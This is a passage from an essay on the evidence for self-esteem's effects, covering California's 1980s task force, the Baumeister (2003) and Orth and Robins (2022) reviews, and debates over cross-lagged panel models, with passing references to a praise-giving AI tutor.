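Many of the task force's recommendations made sense without any theory of self-esteem. *California's Newest Export*, a Los Angeles Times article from June 1990, counts 46 recommendations, including parenting courses in schools, job-site child care and a suitable penalty for every juvenile crime. Other recommendations, such as training every teacher in self-esteem, depended on the theory.

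Several members added dissenting opinions. David Shannahoff-Khalsa, a neuroscience researcher and yoga teacher, refused to sign the report and told the Los Angeles Times that it was "propaganda", because nobody had shown that self-esteem played a causal role in any of the six problems. Vasconcellos called this "an accurate criticism" but said it was wrong to conclude that nothing could be done. He said the task force had relied on much evidence beyond the professors' reviews. It had held public hearings and heard from people who ran self-esteem programmes, but their testimony had the same limitation as the counsellor's impression of dropouts.

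The public heard a simpler account of the findings. According to Gottlieb (2018) in *How We Got to Be So Self-Absorbed*, a review of the journalist Will Storr's book *Selfie*, news agencies reported in January 1989, when the first findings came out, that academic research had linked low self-esteem to social problems. Many people concluded that the task force had been right. Storr later found a tape of a meeting at which a Berkeley researcher presented the findings to the task force. According to Kielty and Radke, the researcher said that the results were compelling for education but weaker in other areas, and that heavy drinking might cause feelings of worthlessness instead of the reverse. The researcher also said that everyone should avoid "the sin of overselling".

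Storr told Routledge (2019), in *How the Self-Esteem Myth Has Damaged Society and Us*, that Vasconcellos had deliberately lied about the science and tried to cover it up. The tape is good evidence that the task force knew how weak the findings were, and the report oversold them anyway. The charge of a cover-up is harder to support, because Vasconcellos was a named editor of the volume in which Smelser called the results disappointing. Storr also overstates the science when he says it showed that self-esteem had no causal effect, since it had only failed to establish one.

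Gottlieb suggests that the professors didn't protest because Vasconcellos, as chairman of Ways and Means, could cause trouble for their university. By 1991, however, one of them, Harry Specht, a Berkeley dean and co-author of the volume's chapter on child abuse, was complaining to a newspaper about "this self-esteem nonsense."

Baumeister and colleagues write that the task force disbanded in 1995, but this is almost certainly a mistake. The Los Angeles Times reported in June 1990 that the law required the task force to close on June 30, and according to the California State Archives guide, the legislature neither extended its mandate nor replaced it. A private group, the National Council for Self-Esteem, carried on the work.

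### Counties and schools

The movement grew quickly after the task force closed. In 1987 Vasconcellos had persuaded the legislature to encourage every county to form its own task force, and Education Week reported that 50 of the 58 had done so by March 1991. Louisiana, Maryland and Virginia had set up state task forces.

Some school programmes existed before the task force gave them official respectability. The Power of Positive Students, founded in 1982, had 5,000 subscribing schools in the United States and Canada by 1991. It sold videos, workbooks and posters. Each month had a different theme, such as goal setting or belief in oneself, which teachers worked into announcements and lessons. The full programme cost $2,000, though most schools spent about $450 a year.

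Other exercises were simpler. In New York, children tried tongue twisters, applauded one another and wrote slogans such as "I am an artist" on their schoolwork. People who were at school in the 1990s told Kielty and Radke about a class that had to sing "I Have Confidence" from *The Sound of Music* every morning, and about a teacher who made any child who insulted a classmate give five compliments.

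Advocates' favourite example was Moreland, a district of eight schools in San Jose, where the superintendent, Robert Reasoner, had introduced a self-esteem programme in the mid-1980s. He told Education Week that achievement scores had since risen by 10 per cent, that annual vandalism costs had fallen from over $1,000 per school to $187, and that 89 per cent of students now went on to higher education, up from 65 per cent. But Moreland had also involved pupils in setting discipline rules, introduced more group work and changed its grading to reward progress. Any of these changes might have helped without changing pupils' self-esteem, and there was no similar district without the programme for comparison. Reasoner himself said there were undoubtedly many factors.

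In the research volume's review of education, self-esteem accounted for only 3 or 4 per cent of the variation in pupils' performance, a correlation of .17 to .20. Smelser told Education Week that this was nothing like scientific proof, but that the evidence on education was strong enough to deserve a closer look, unlike the evidence on most of the other problems. His view was reasonable, since a correlation of .20 would matter if self-esteem improved performance. Martin Ford, an education researcher at Stanford, thought that achievement produced self-worth instead, and said this was why most programmes made pupils feel good for only a few hours.

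Some of the movement's own members came to a similar view. In *Self-Esteem Movement Gains Mainstream Respect*, a 1996 Los Angeles Times article, B. David Brooks, who had served on the task force, contrasts "feel-good" programmes with "do-good" ones. His organization taught core values to pupils in about 6,000 schools, on the theory that children who behave well will come to think well of themselves. This reverses the "vaccine" argument that raising self-esteem improves behaviour. If Brooks was right, schools could raise self-esteem without targeting it directly.

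### Acting before the evidence was in

The movement had a serious argument for acting before the research was complete. Martin Covington, who contributed to the research volume, wrote that to give up on self-esteem now would be "to admit defeat before exploring all our options". Baumeister and colleagues accept that therapists and teachers can't tell people who need help to wait a few decades for researchers to finish.

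Vasconcellos also argued that the task force could save money. In a speech that Kielty and Radke play, he says that keeping three people from life in prison, or ten from dropping out of school, would save taxpayers billions. His estimate is far too high. He wrote elsewhere that a year of the task force's budget would pay to imprison one felon for fourteen years, or $17,500 a year. At that rate, keeping three people out of prison for forty years each would save $2.1 million. That is still nearly three times what the task force cost, and at that price even a small chance of success could justify the attempt.

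This argument justifies an inquiry and perhaps a few trial programmes. It is a weaker justification for programmes in thousands of schools, which could have spent the time and money on something else. In 1991, California was encouraging schools to use a $6.3 million restructuring fund for self-esteem programmes while it was cutting education and social spending. Specht told Education Week that anyone who wanted to give a child low self-esteem should let the child go hungry.

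The need to act early does not excuse a failure to check the results. Smelser's cautious experiments would have let schools start at once and stop if nothing improved. Instead, many schools bought materials that even a member of the National Council's executive board said contained "an enormous amount of junk". In 1996 Vasconcellos said the task force had asked whether self-esteem was important and that the answer was clearly yes. Baumeister and colleagues thought it had perhaps been reasonable to begin before the data were in, but by 2003 they had plenty of data and found no evidence that boosting self-esteem brought benefits.

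## Two reviews of what high self-esteem causes

In 2001, Baumeister and colleagues searched a database for work on self-esteem and found 15,059 publications. They wanted to know whether high self-esteem causes good outcomes, so they dropped studies of what raises it and looked for research that measured outcomes objectively and provided evidence about cause. They found relatively few such studies and discussed them one at a time instead of pooling the results. Nineteen years after their review appeared, Orth and Robins reviewed a much larger literature, used meta-analyses wherever they could, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. But the two reviews report almost the same number for schoolwork, the outcome that researchers had studied most carefully by 2003.

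### Why Baumeister and colleagues distrusted self-reports

People who describe themselves favourably on a self-esteem questionnaire also tend to describe themselves favourably when researchers ask how popular or healthy they are, so the two sets of answers will correlate even if self-esteem affects nothing. Some people with low scores also judge almost everything negatively, which adds to the correlation.

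Physical attractiveness is a good example. Diener, Wolsic and Fujita asked people to rate their own looks, and the ratings correlated .59 with self-esteem. They also had judges rate photographs of the same people. The judges' ratings correlated .14 with self-esteem for head-and-shoulders photographs and .06 for full-length ones. When the researchers removed flattering extras such as jewellery, the correlation was .00.

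Buhrmester and colleagues found a similar gap in social skills. College students with high self-esteem rated themselves much better at starting relationships (r = .63), better at standing up to objectionable behaviour (.40) and somewhat better at handling conflict (.20). When their roommates rated them, the correlations fell to .38, .15 and .01, and only the first was statistically significant.

Roommates were also biased, giving higher skill ratings to students they believed had high self-esteem, whatever those students' own scores were. Baumeister and colleagues had to accept self-reports for some outcomes, such as happiness, because no objective measure of them exists.

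### Schoolwork

Pupils with high self-esteem do somewhat better at school, but researchers disagree about why. In a meta-analysis of 128 studies with more than 200,000 participants, Hansford and Hattie found an average correlation of .21 to .26 between self-regard and performance.

Bachman and O'Malley followed more than 1,600 young men from tenth grade in 1966 until 1974. They had hoped to show that self-esteem helps people succeed. But once they accounted for family background, ability and early school performance, the link between self-esteem in high school and final level of education was .072, and the link to occupational status was .061. Neither was significant. They concluded that the background factors had produced both the self-esteem and the education.

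Rosenberg and two colleagues analysed data on nearly 1,900 boys from the same project. They estimated that grades had an effect of .15 on self-esteem, but that self-esteem had an effect of only .08 on grades, which was not significant. Baumeister and colleagues take this as evidence against an effect, because with so many boys even a weak one would probably have been significant. However, a plain correlation of .05 is significant in a sample of 1,900. If .08 was not, the estimate from Rosenberg's statistical model must have been much less precise than the sample size suggests. The study therefore could not distinguish a small effect from none.

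Other studies also found little evidence that self-esteem improves achievement. Pottebaum, Keith and Ehly tested more than 23,000 high school students twice, two years apart. Early self-esteem correlated .11 with later achievement, and early achievement correlated .12 with later self-esteem. The researchers thought it unlikely that each would affect the other about equally, and concluded that something else caused both. Among 600 Norwegian children, Skaalvik and Hagtvet found that good schoolwork raised self-esteem, but self-esteem did not improve schoolwork. In some of their analyses, though, children who thought they were good at schoolwork later did better.

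School programmes had a poor record. Scheirer and Kraut reviewed evaluations of them in 1979 and generally found no association between changes in pupils' views of themselves and changes in their achievement. They considered whether poor measurement could explain the result, as Smelser did ten years later, but unlike him they decided that the theory was probably wrong.

In the most striking experiment, Forsyth and Kerr (1999) studied college students who had got a C, D or F on the first exam of a course. Every week the professor emailed each student a review question. Some students, chosen at random, also received a message encouraging them to take responsibility for their results, and others received one meant to maintain their self-worth. The messages made no difference to the C students. But D and F students who received the self-worth messages did significantly worse on later tests than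 those in the other groups.

Baumeister and colleagues suggest that students work partly to earn the right to feel good about themselves, so a professor who makes them feel good regardless of their work removes a reason to do it. This explanation is a guess about one experiment in one course. But its self-worth messages resemble those the AI tutor sends to struggling pupils, and random assignment makes the experiment better evidence of cause than the long-term studies.

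### Relationships, violence and drugs

People with high self-esteem believe others like them, but others mostly like them no more than anyone else. When Bishop and Inderbitzen asked 542 ninth-graders to name the classmates they liked most and least, popularity was unrelated to self-esteem, though pupils with no mutual friendships had lower self-esteem than the rest. In an experiment by Brockner and Lloyd, pairs of strangers talked for ten minutes. People with high self-esteem expected their partners to like them more, but partners liked both groups equally. It was the people with low self-esteem who misjudged, underestimating how much their partners liked them.

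People with high self-esteem made a different impression after criticism. Heatherton and Vohs told some participants that they had done far worse than their peers on a difficult test. In conversations afterwards, those with high self-esteem came across as antagonistic, and their partners liked them less than they liked people with low self-esteem.

In romantic relationships, people with low self-esteem tend to doubt their partners' love and expect rejection. But Baumeister and colleagues found no good evidence that these relationships end sooner. One reason may be that people with high self-esteem are more willing to leave when problems arise.

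To study aggression, Bushman and Baumeister let participants punish an opponent with blasts of unpleasant noise. Self-esteem did not predict how loud or long the blasts were, but narcissism did when the opponent had insulted the participant. In a Finnish study by Salmivalli and colleagues, teenagers with defensive high self-esteem were more likely than others to bully, while those with more secure high self-esteem were more likely to defend the victims.

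In one strong study, however, Trzesniewski and colleagues followed about 800 children from age 11 to 13 and found that those with low self-esteem later behaved worse, according to parents, teachers and interviewers (r = −.19 to −.21). The relationship held after the researchers controlled for family and peer relationships, intelligence and social class. Baumeister and colleagues call the study the best available evidence that low self-esteem contributes to delinquency, and concede that there is probably a weak effect.

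There was little evidence that self-esteem worked as a "social vaccine" against drugs and early sex. In a study of about a thousand New Zealanders, self-esteem in late childhood did not predict drinking or drug use at 15. In another study of similar size, girls with higher self-esteem at 11 were more likely to have had sex before they were 15. Most studies of smoking found little or no relationship, although in Calgary girls with low self-esteem were about three times as likely as other girls to try cigarettes. Bulimia was the clearest exception. Even between identical twins, the one with bulimic symptoms had lower self-esteem than the one without.

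### Persistence and happiness

Self-esteem did seem to help people after a failure. Di Paula and Campbell had participants fail either once or three times. People with high self-esteem kept trying longer than people with low self-esteem after one failure, but gave up sooner after three if they had something else to try. This persistence ought to help students learn algebra, so it is odd that the benefit hardly appears in school marks.

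Self-esteem was linked much more strongly with happiness than with schoolwork. Among more than 13,000 college students in 31 countries, it correlated .47 with life satisfaction. Baumeister and colleagues admit that no study had shown that self-esteem causes happiness, and that success or a cheerful temperament might cause both. They also point out that correlations with school marks had once looked promising. Yet they are persuaded that self-esteem makes people happier. They may be right, but they accept weaker evidence for happiness than they demand for schoolwork.

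### The 2003 verdict

Baumeister and colleagues sort the benefits of high self-esteem into two categories, "enhanced initiative and pleasant feelings". Initiative includes persisting after failure, starting conversations and speaking up against a group. They found no evidence that therapy or school programmes bring benefits by boosting self-esteem, and they advise against widespread efforts to raise it in the hope that other improvements will follow. They still favour praise as a reward for good behaviour and self-improvement. Orth and Robins quote them as calling self-esteem "not a major predictor or cause of almost anything", with happiness as a possible exception.

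Finding no evidence of benefits is different from showing that there are none. Newspapers and magazines mostly ignored the difference and ran headlines about the "self-esteem myth".

Looking back in 2018, Baumeister and Vohs stood by the review's verdict. They recalled that all four authors had changed their views while working on it, and they thought the self-esteem movement had damaged psychology's reputation. Newer long-term studies had begun to report benefits, but Baumeister and Vohs replied that these were mostly things like liking one's job more rather than getting a better one. They suggested that schools would gain more from teaching self-control, though Baumeister's best-known theory on that subject has since been challenged.

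### The 2022 review

Orth and Robins relied mainly on longitudinal studies, in which researchers measure the same people at least twice. The table gives the average prospective effects from the meta-analyses they collected. These effects adjust for each outcome's earlier level. The confidence interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, and an effect is not statistically significant if its interval includes zero.

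| Later outcome | Effect of self-esteem | 95% confidence interval | Studies | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of relationships | .08 | .06 to .10 | 35 | 21,995 |
| School achievement | .08 | .07 to .09 | 60 | 49,266 |
| Job satisfaction | .09 | .07 to .11 | 15 | 14,374 |
| Job success | .08 | .01 to .16 | 6 | 3,360 |
| Income | .05 | −.00 to .10 | 7 | 7,534 |
| Job resources | .10 | .05 to .15 | 6 | 2,782 |
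| Job stressors | −.09 | −.19 to .01 | 4 | 1,770 |
| Depression | −.16 | −.18 to −.14 | 77 | 35,501 |
| Anxiety | −.10 | −.14 to −.06 | 18 | 3,597 |

Ignoring the minus signs, the nine effects average .09, which Orth and Robins round to .10.

The school figure of .08 comes from a 2004 meta-analysis by Valentine, DuBois and Cooper, in which every study used grades or test scores. It equals Rosenberg's estimate, but because it is based on 60 studies, it is clearly different from zero. Someone who reads studies one at a time and counts how many reach significance can easily mistake a small real effect for no effect, which seems to be part of what happened in 2003.

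Valentine and colleagues' figure of .08 also covers pupils' beliefs about their academic ability, which had stronger effects than global self-esteem. Global self-esteem, which the tutor is meant to raise, therefore probably has an effect below .08.

Harris and Orth (2020) found that the link between self-esteem and relationships runs in both directions at every stage of life. The effect of self-esteem was stronger when people described their own relationships than when others did. Cameron and Granger's meta-analysis, which excluded self-reports of relationships, found that self-esteem correlated .15 with the quality of relationships and .11 with social acceptance, but only .02 with whether relationships lasted. Most of their data came from a single point in time, so the correlations don't show what causes what.

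The income figure counts against Vasconcellos's hope that self-esteem would raise tax revenue, though one study using national records found that self-esteem in adolescence predicted income at age 31.

The strongest result concerns depression. *Does low self-esteem predict depression and anxiety?* (Sowislo and Orth, 2013) compared the theory that low self-esteem makes people vulnerable to depression with the theory that depression lowers self-esteem. Self-esteem predicted later depression (−.16) more strongly than depression predicted later self-esteem (−.08), which favours the first theory. For anxiety, the two effects were nearly equal (−.10 and −.08). In their text, Orth and Robins give −.08 for the effect of self-esteem on anxiety, but that figure is for the effect of anxiety on self-esteem.

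Orth and Robins used individual studies for physical health and antisocial behaviour because no comparable meta-analysis existed for either. In one study, adolescents with low self-esteem were more likely to have a criminal conviction by age 26, even after the researchers adjusted for sex, social class and depression. They were also less fit, but their body mass index was no different and they were no more likely to be unemployed for long periods.

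Orth and Robins conclude that high self-esteem helps people in all six areas they examined: relationships, school, work, mental health, physical health and antisocial behaviour. They grant that longitudinal data cannot prove causation, but they find it hard to think of another explanation that fits so many results.

### How much .10 is worth

A correlation of .10 is small by the usual conventions. Orth and Robins argue that those conventions don't apply to prospective effects, because most outcomes are stable over time. If one year's marks correlate .70 with the next year's, earlier marks already account for 49 per cent of the variation in later marks, and self-esteem can add to the prediction only by explaining some of the other 51 per cent. They have a fair point that it is hard for any factor to reach .10, but this doesn't make the benefit to a pupil any larger.

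They also compare self-esteem with other supposed causes. Self-efficacy, the belief that one can do a particular task, has a prospective effect of .07 on academic performance, and secure attachment to other people has an effect of .05 on substance use. Growth mindset, a theory with its own problems, has an average correlation of .10 with academic results. So an effect of .10 is typical for psychology, but it may still be too small to be worth pursuing.

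They compare self-esteem's effect with those of medicines. Ibuprofen's effect on pain is equivalent to a correlation of .14, and aspirin's effect on the risk of dying from a heart attack to one of .02. Ibuprofen's figure is larger than the .10 for self-esteem, so only aspirin supports the claim that self-esteem does better than some accepted drugs. Aspirin is also cheap, and the outcome is death. Researchers established its effect by giving it to some people and not to others, and nobody has comparable evidence for self-esteem.

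What would .10 mean for a school? Suppose that 1,000 pupils have marks that follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, and that the pass mark is 45. About 159 of them will fail. Now suppose that a programme raises every pupil's self-esteem by half a standard deviation, and that the whole prospective effect is causal. The average mark then rises by

.10 × 0.5 × 15 = 0.75.

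No pupil or teacher would notice a difference of three-quarters of a mark, but the number who fail drops to about 147, or to about 149 with the school figure of .08. The effect on depression is larger. If 159 pupils would have scored above a cut-off for depressive symptoms, also one standard deviation from the average, the same programme would reduce that number to about 140.

Orth and Robins add that small effects accumulate. If pupils' self-esteem stays higher, and 70 per cent of each year's gain in marks carries over to the next, the gain is 0.75 of a mark in the first year and about 1.3 in the second. After several years it approaches 0.75 / (1 − .70), or 2.5 marks, and the number of failures approaches 122. But if the boost to self-esteem fades after a term, the gain does not accumulate.

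### The exchange of 2022

Three of the 2003 review's four authors responded in *Feeling good without doing good* (Krueger, Baumeister and Vohs, 2022). They caution that effects on objectively measured outcomes depend on which outcome and which area of life researchers choose. The appeal of high self-esteem, they write, is still largely "a matter of mind and memory, not behavior." In their view, people with high self-esteem have a generally positive outlook, which colours what they report about their jobs, health and relationships.

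Orth and Robins (2022) reply in *The Benefits of Self-Esteem* by listing objective outcomes that self-esteem predicts, including test scores, school dropout, employment, antidepressant prescriptions and criminal convictions. They add that objective measures have faults too, since the police never detect most delinquent acts.

They also deny that a positive outlook could explain the results based on self-reports. A woman who sees her marriage too favorably will do so in both years, and the analysis controls for her first answer when it examines her second. This would remove the bias if her first answer captured all of it, but critics of the statistical model doubt that one earlier answer can. Harris and Orth also found a stronger effect in self-reports, as Krueger and his colleagues would expect. But a positive outlook can't explain the results for grades and test scores.

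Orth and Robins point out that the 2003 review had recommended the method they use. In that review, Baumeister and colleagues wrote that if self-esteem predicts later school performance after controlling for earlier performance, researchers may tentatively infer that self-esteem is a cause. They called this a highly conservative test, because it ignores any benefit that self-esteem had already produced by the first measurement.

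Eddie Brummelman, a psychologist who studies how children come to see themselves, accepted that self-esteem has modest benefits and asked how adults could raise it safely. He warned that well-meant methods such as inflated praise might lower children's self-esteem or make them narcissistic, and he called for randomized controlled trials. Orth and Robins agreed that trials were needed.

### Can anyone raise self-esteem, and does it help?

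Orth and Robins cite three meta-analyses of attempts to raise self-esteem. Haney and Durlak (1998) and O'Mara and colleagues (2006) examined programmes for young people, and Niveau and colleagues (2021) examined programmes for adults. All three meta-analyses support the view that such programmes can increase participants' self-esteem.

It is less certain whether programmes improve anything else. Orth and Robins cite the two earlier meta-analyses as evidence that programmes also improve schoolwork and reduce depression and anxiety. This contradicts Baumeister and colleagues' 2003 finding that boosting self-esteem had shown no benefits. Their section on school programmes relies on Scheirer and Kraut's 1979 review and does not discuss Haney and Durlak's meta-analysis, which was already five years old.

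The contradiction is hard to resolve because programmes seldom change only self-esteem, as Leary had pointed out and both reviews acknowledge. A trial could isolate the effect of self-esteem by giving both groups the same lessons in study skills and only one group the self-esteem exercises, much as Forsyth and Kerr sent every student the same review questions.

Orth and Robins are much more cautious about programmes to raise self-esteem than about self-esteem itself. They don't want schools to introduce these programmes until researchers know how to raise self-esteem lastingly, and for whom. They warn that self-esteem produced by a programme may not bring the same benefits as self-esteem that people already have, and that programmes that work in research may fail on a large scale. They would concentrate on people with low self-esteem, who have the most to gain but sometimes react badly to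 affirmations. They also suggest that apps might succeed, because they cost institutions less than school programmes and may appeal more to young people. An AI tutor would have the same advantages as an app, but also all the risks that Orth and Robins describe.

### Facts and thresholds

The two reviews agree on more than their titles suggest. Both accept that high self-esteem feels good and helps people persist after failure, that its links with grades are small, and that indiscriminate praise could encourage narcissism. Neither would have supported the indiscriminate praise that thousands of American schools gave around 1990.

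The two reviews disagree about some facts. Baumeister and colleagues concluded that self-esteem probably has no effect on later achievement. Newer evidence counts against that conclusion, at least to the extent that self-esteem, or something closely related to it, predicts later marks, which are an objective measure. Krueger and colleagues have a better case on relationships and work, because many of the benefits there are self-reported.

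They also disagree about how large an effect has to be to justify acting on it. Orth and Robins regard low self-esteem as one of many risk factors worth trying to change. They say Baumeister and colleagues thought such small effects did not justify spending money on programmes. Statistics alone can't settle this, because the answer depends on what a programme costs and what else the school could do with the time and money.

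The .10 would be enough to justify a cheap programme. A typical school spent $450 a year on the Power of Positive Students. If that had raised the self-esteem of 1,000 pupils by half a standard deviation, and all of the .10 were causal, it would have prevented about 12 failures at less than $40 each, not counting lesson time. Few school reforms cost so little for what they achieve, and adding praise to an AI tutor costs even less. The main difficulty is whether the gains in self-esteem last and whether they are of a kind that improves marks. Even $450 is too much for a programme whose effects fade by spring or don't extend to marks.

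## Why long-term studies have not settled the causal question

Even a cheap self-esteem programme is justified only if self-esteem causes the outcomes it predicts. Most of the evidence that it does comes from one statistical method, the cross-lagged panel model, which can produce an estimated effect of about .10 even from data in which self-esteem has no effect.

### How an effect can appear from nothing

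The model produces prospective effects like those Orth and Robins collected. Researchers measure two qualities in the same people at least twice, then predict each later score from both earlier scores to look for effects in both directions.

When researchers predict June marks from self-esteem, they adjust for September marks, because good pupils may already have thought well of themselves in September. The adjustment works fully only if September marks accurately reflect how good the pupils were.

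Suppose that self-esteem correlates .30 with marks in September and .30 with marks in June, and that marks correlate .70 from one exam to the next. The prospective effect is

(.30 − .30 × .70) / (1 − .30²) = .09 / .91 = .10.

Yet pupils with high self-esteem have not improved relative to their classmates. If marks have an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 15 in both September and June, pupils who are one standard deviation above average in self-esteem average 64.5 both times.

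A shared cause and some luck are enough to produce these numbers. Suppose each pupil's attainment stays the same all year, and an exam mark is that attainment plus luck, such as a good night's sleep. If luck accounts for 30 per cent of the variation in marks, marks on two exams correlate .70. Suppose also that a calm home raises both self-esteem and attainment, and correlates .60 with each. Self-esteem and attainment then correlate .60 × .60 = .36, and luck reduces the correlation between self-esteem and marks to .36 × √.70, or .30.

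Suppose two pupils, Amira and Ben, both get 60 in September. Amira's self-esteem is one standard deviation above average and Ben's is one below. Pupils with high self-esteem tend to have higher attainment, so Amira was probably a little unlucky in September and Ben a little lucky. On average, pupils like Amira have an attainment of 61.5 and pupils like Ben 58.5. Luck in June is unrelated to luck in September, so these are also their average marks in June. Neither pupil's attainment has changed, but self-esteem appears to have put Amira three marks ahead. This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually lucky or unlucky scores to be followed by more typical ones.

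Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, simulated data under realistic assumptions and found that the cross-lagged panel model was very likely to show effects that did not exist and sometimes underestimated real ones. The preprint *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* reports a test of the model on random pairs of variables from a large long-term study. The only requirement was that the two variables correlate between .20 and .70. The model showed significant "causal" effects in 98 per cent of the pairs, and the median effect was larger than the median in the published literature.

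The example of Amira and Ben shows only that a published effect could be spurious. The same three correlations can also arise if self-esteem does improve marks. Suppose there is no calm home and no luck in the exams, and each pupil's self-esteem stays constant. Measured in standard deviations, each year's marks are .67 times last year's marks, plus .10 times self-esteem, plus new influences unrelated to either. After some years the boost from self-esteem balances the fading of earlier gains, and the correlation between self-esteem and marks settles at .10 / (1 − .67), or .30. Marks again correlate .70 from one year to the next.

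If this second account is true, permanently raising a pupil's self-esteem by one standard deviation adds 1.5 marks in the first year and eventually 4.5, but if the calm home explains everything, the same increase adds none. A developer cannot use a study with two measurements to determine which of these to expect.

### The reanalyses

Kimmo Sorjonen and his colleagues have reanalysed several meta-analyses that used the cross-lagged panel model, adding two checks to the usual calculation.

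One check runs the prediction backwards in time. If self-esteem raises marks, they argue, then among pupils with the same marks in June, those with high self-esteem should have started lower in September and climbed further, so the backward effect should be negative. If regression to the mean explains the original result, the backward effect should be positive, because luck distorts the prediction the same way in both directions. The other check tests whether self-esteem predicts the change in marks without adjusting for starting marks. For an outcome that self-esteem is supposed to reduce, such as depression, all the signs are reversed.

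The table shows the results for the made-up marks and for four published outcomes.

| Outcome | Effect on later outcome, adjusted for earlier | Effect on earlier outcome, adjusted for later | Effect on change, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks (made up) | .10 | .10 | .00 |
| Academic self-esteem | .10 | .37 | −.17 |
| Social self-esteem | .09 | .32 | −.14 |
| Eating disorders | −.08 | −.20 | .08 |
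| Depression | −.16 | −.36 | .12 |

The two rows on academic and social self-esteem come from *Spurious prospective effects between general and domain-specific self-esteem* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2024), which reanalysed a meta-analysis by Dapp and colleagues of 43 samples with 24,668 participants. The meta-analysis had concluded that global self-esteem and self-esteem in particular areas raise each other. That conclusion matters to anyone who hopes that general praise will make pupils more confident in algebra. Sorjonen and Melin examined eight areas in both directions, and all 16 backward effects were positive.

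The eating disorder figures come from Sorjonen, Ghaderi and Melin (2025), *Meta-analytic prospective associations between self-esteem and eating disorders appear to be spurious*. The meta-analysis they reanalysed had described a vicious circle in which low self-esteem leads to eating disorders, which lower self-esteem further.

Depression matters most here because it was the strongest result in the 2022 review. Sorjonen and three colleagues challenged that result in 2022, and *The Spurious Prospective Associations Model (SPAM)* (Sorjonen, Melin and Nilsonne, 2025) gives the correlations from five datasets behind the challenge. Self-esteem correlated −.51 with depression at the same time and −.39 with depression at the next measurement, while the two measurements of depression correlated .53. Putting these figures into the formulas gives the bottom row of the table, including the −.16 that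 Sowislo and Orth had reported.

The correlations also suggest that a difference in stability could explain why self-esteem predicts depression better than depression predicts self-esteem, a result that Sowislo and Orth took as support for their theory. The correlations across time were almost the same in both directions (−.39 and −.41), but self-esteem scores were much more stable than depression scores (.70 against .53). A less stable outcome leaves more for any other predictor to explain, so self-esteem would appear to have the larger effect even if neither influenced the other.

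Sorjonen and his colleagues propose that a general trait, such as a negative outlook, influences both self-esteem and depression, and that questionnaires measure both imperfectly. They simulated data on these assumptions, with neither self-esteem nor depression affecting the other, and closely reproduced the published effects. They did the same for self-esteem and relationships, and for pupils' achievement and their beliefs about their academic ability.

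### Whether the checks work

Lucas and several colleagues object that an unexpected sign on one of these checks does not show that an effect is spurious. The example with made-up marks supports their objection. In the second account, self-esteem improves marks every year by construction, but the correlations are the same as in the calm-home account. The backward effect is therefore still .10 and the effect on change is still zero, so a real effect that has reached equilibrium fails both checks.

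Sorjonen and colleagues reply that researchers should usually require an effect on unadjusted change before claiming a cause, and that their critics worry too much about missing real effects and too little about reporting false ones. Sorjonen and Melin also tried the checks on a case where the cause was known, by adding stones to containers and weighing them, and the signs came out as they predicted. But stones stay in a container, while gains in pupils' marks may fade from year to year, as the gains in the second account do.

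In *On Model Interpretability and Time-Reversal Testing in Analyses of Reciprocal Effects*, Núñez-Regueiro, Marsh and colleagues (2026) criticize related reanalyses of pupils' beliefs about their academic ability. They argue that the alternative models were badly specified, and that the result of a corrected backward test is consistent with the theory that such beliefs and achievement improve each other. Even if they are right, their result is about academic beliefs, not global self-esteem.

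Sorjonen and Melin's 2024 conclusion that all the effects were spurious therefore goes too far. The 2025 paper on the general model concludes more carefully that the theories it challenges may be false, but that the reanalyses do not prove it. The reanalyses are still a serious problem for the 2022 review, in which Orth and Robins found it hard to think of another explanation that fitted so many results. A shared cause combined with imperfect measurement fits many of them.

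### Comparing people with themselves

A third measurement can help distinguish the two accounts. If the calm-home account is right, marks on the first and third exams will still correlate .70, because a student's marks differ between exams only by luck. If self-esteem improves marks, the correlation will fall to about .50, because the influence of the first year's marks fades.

*A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman, 2015) proposed the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, which uses this extra information. It splits each score into a person's usual level and a temporary departure from it, then estimates prospective effects only among the departures. Researchers can then test whether a pupil whose self-esteem is higher than usual for her later gets marks that are higher than usual for her, rather than whether pupils with high self-esteem do better than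 other pupils. A calm home that never changes affects only the usual levels, so it can't produce a prospective effect between the departures.

*Testing Prospective Effects in Longitudinal Research* (Orth, Clark and colleagues, 2021) compared seven models of self-esteem and depression in ten samples, each measured at least four times. Five of the models often failed to produce a usable solution. In the traditional model, the estimated effect of self-esteem on later depression was −.13, close to the earlier −.16. In the random-intercept model, it was −.03 and not quite statistically significant.

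Orth and colleagues do not regard the second figure as a refutation, because the two models estimate different effects. Suppose parental warmth raises children's self-esteem, but each parent's warmth hardly varies from year to year. The random-intercept model could not detect this effect, because it relies on departures from each parent's usual level of warmth, and there would be almost none. It also detects only temporary effects, while a school or an AI developer presumably wants lasting ones. Orth and colleagues add that the traditional model gave much more consistent results across the ten samples.

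Defenders of the traditional model are right that a small effect of temporary ups and downs in self-esteem does not rule out a larger effect of a lasting rise. Their appeal to consistent results is weaker, since a biased method can also give consistent results, like bathroom scales that always read two kilos too heavy. The traditional model also keeps the comparison between different people, where the effects of a calm home or a gloomy temperament can be mistaken for effects of self-esteem.

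In *Why Most Cross-Lagged Models Are False*, a 2020 post on the blog Replication Index, Schimmack also objects that the traditional model doesn't fit the data. In one of the ten samples, students at Berkeley, depression scores correlated about .43 after one year, .45 after two and .40 after three. If each year's depression depended only on the year before, the two-year figure should have been about .43 × .43, or .18. Something stable was keeping the same students near the top of the scale. When Schimmack allowed for temporary influences on each year's answers, the effect of self-esteem on depression disappeared. In a second sample, surveyed every two months, the same method left a small but significant effect of −.08. Self-esteem may therefore affect depression over months but not over years, though two samples are too few to show this.

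Other studies that compare people with themselves have also found effects:

- **Depression.** Masselink, Van Roekel and colleagues (2018), in *The Longitudinal Association Between Self-esteem and Depressive Symptoms in Adolescents*, used three samples with about 3,700 young people in all. When their self-esteem was lower than usual, they had slightly more depressive symptoms a year or so later. Depressive symptoms did not predict later self-esteem. The effects were about as large as in the traditional model, unlike those in the ten samples.
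- **Income.** Bleidorn, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Esteem and Income Over Time*, followed 4,101 Dutch adults for four years. A rise in income predicted higher self-esteem the next year (about .12). A rise in self-esteem barely predicted higher income (about .02), and this effect was not significant in every version of the analysis.
- **Loneliness.** The preprint *Feeling Me in the World of We* covers 19,841 members of the same Dutch panel over 17 annual surveys. Loneliness and self-esteem each predicted the other, with effects that peaked after about two years, but loneliness predicted self-esteem more strongly.

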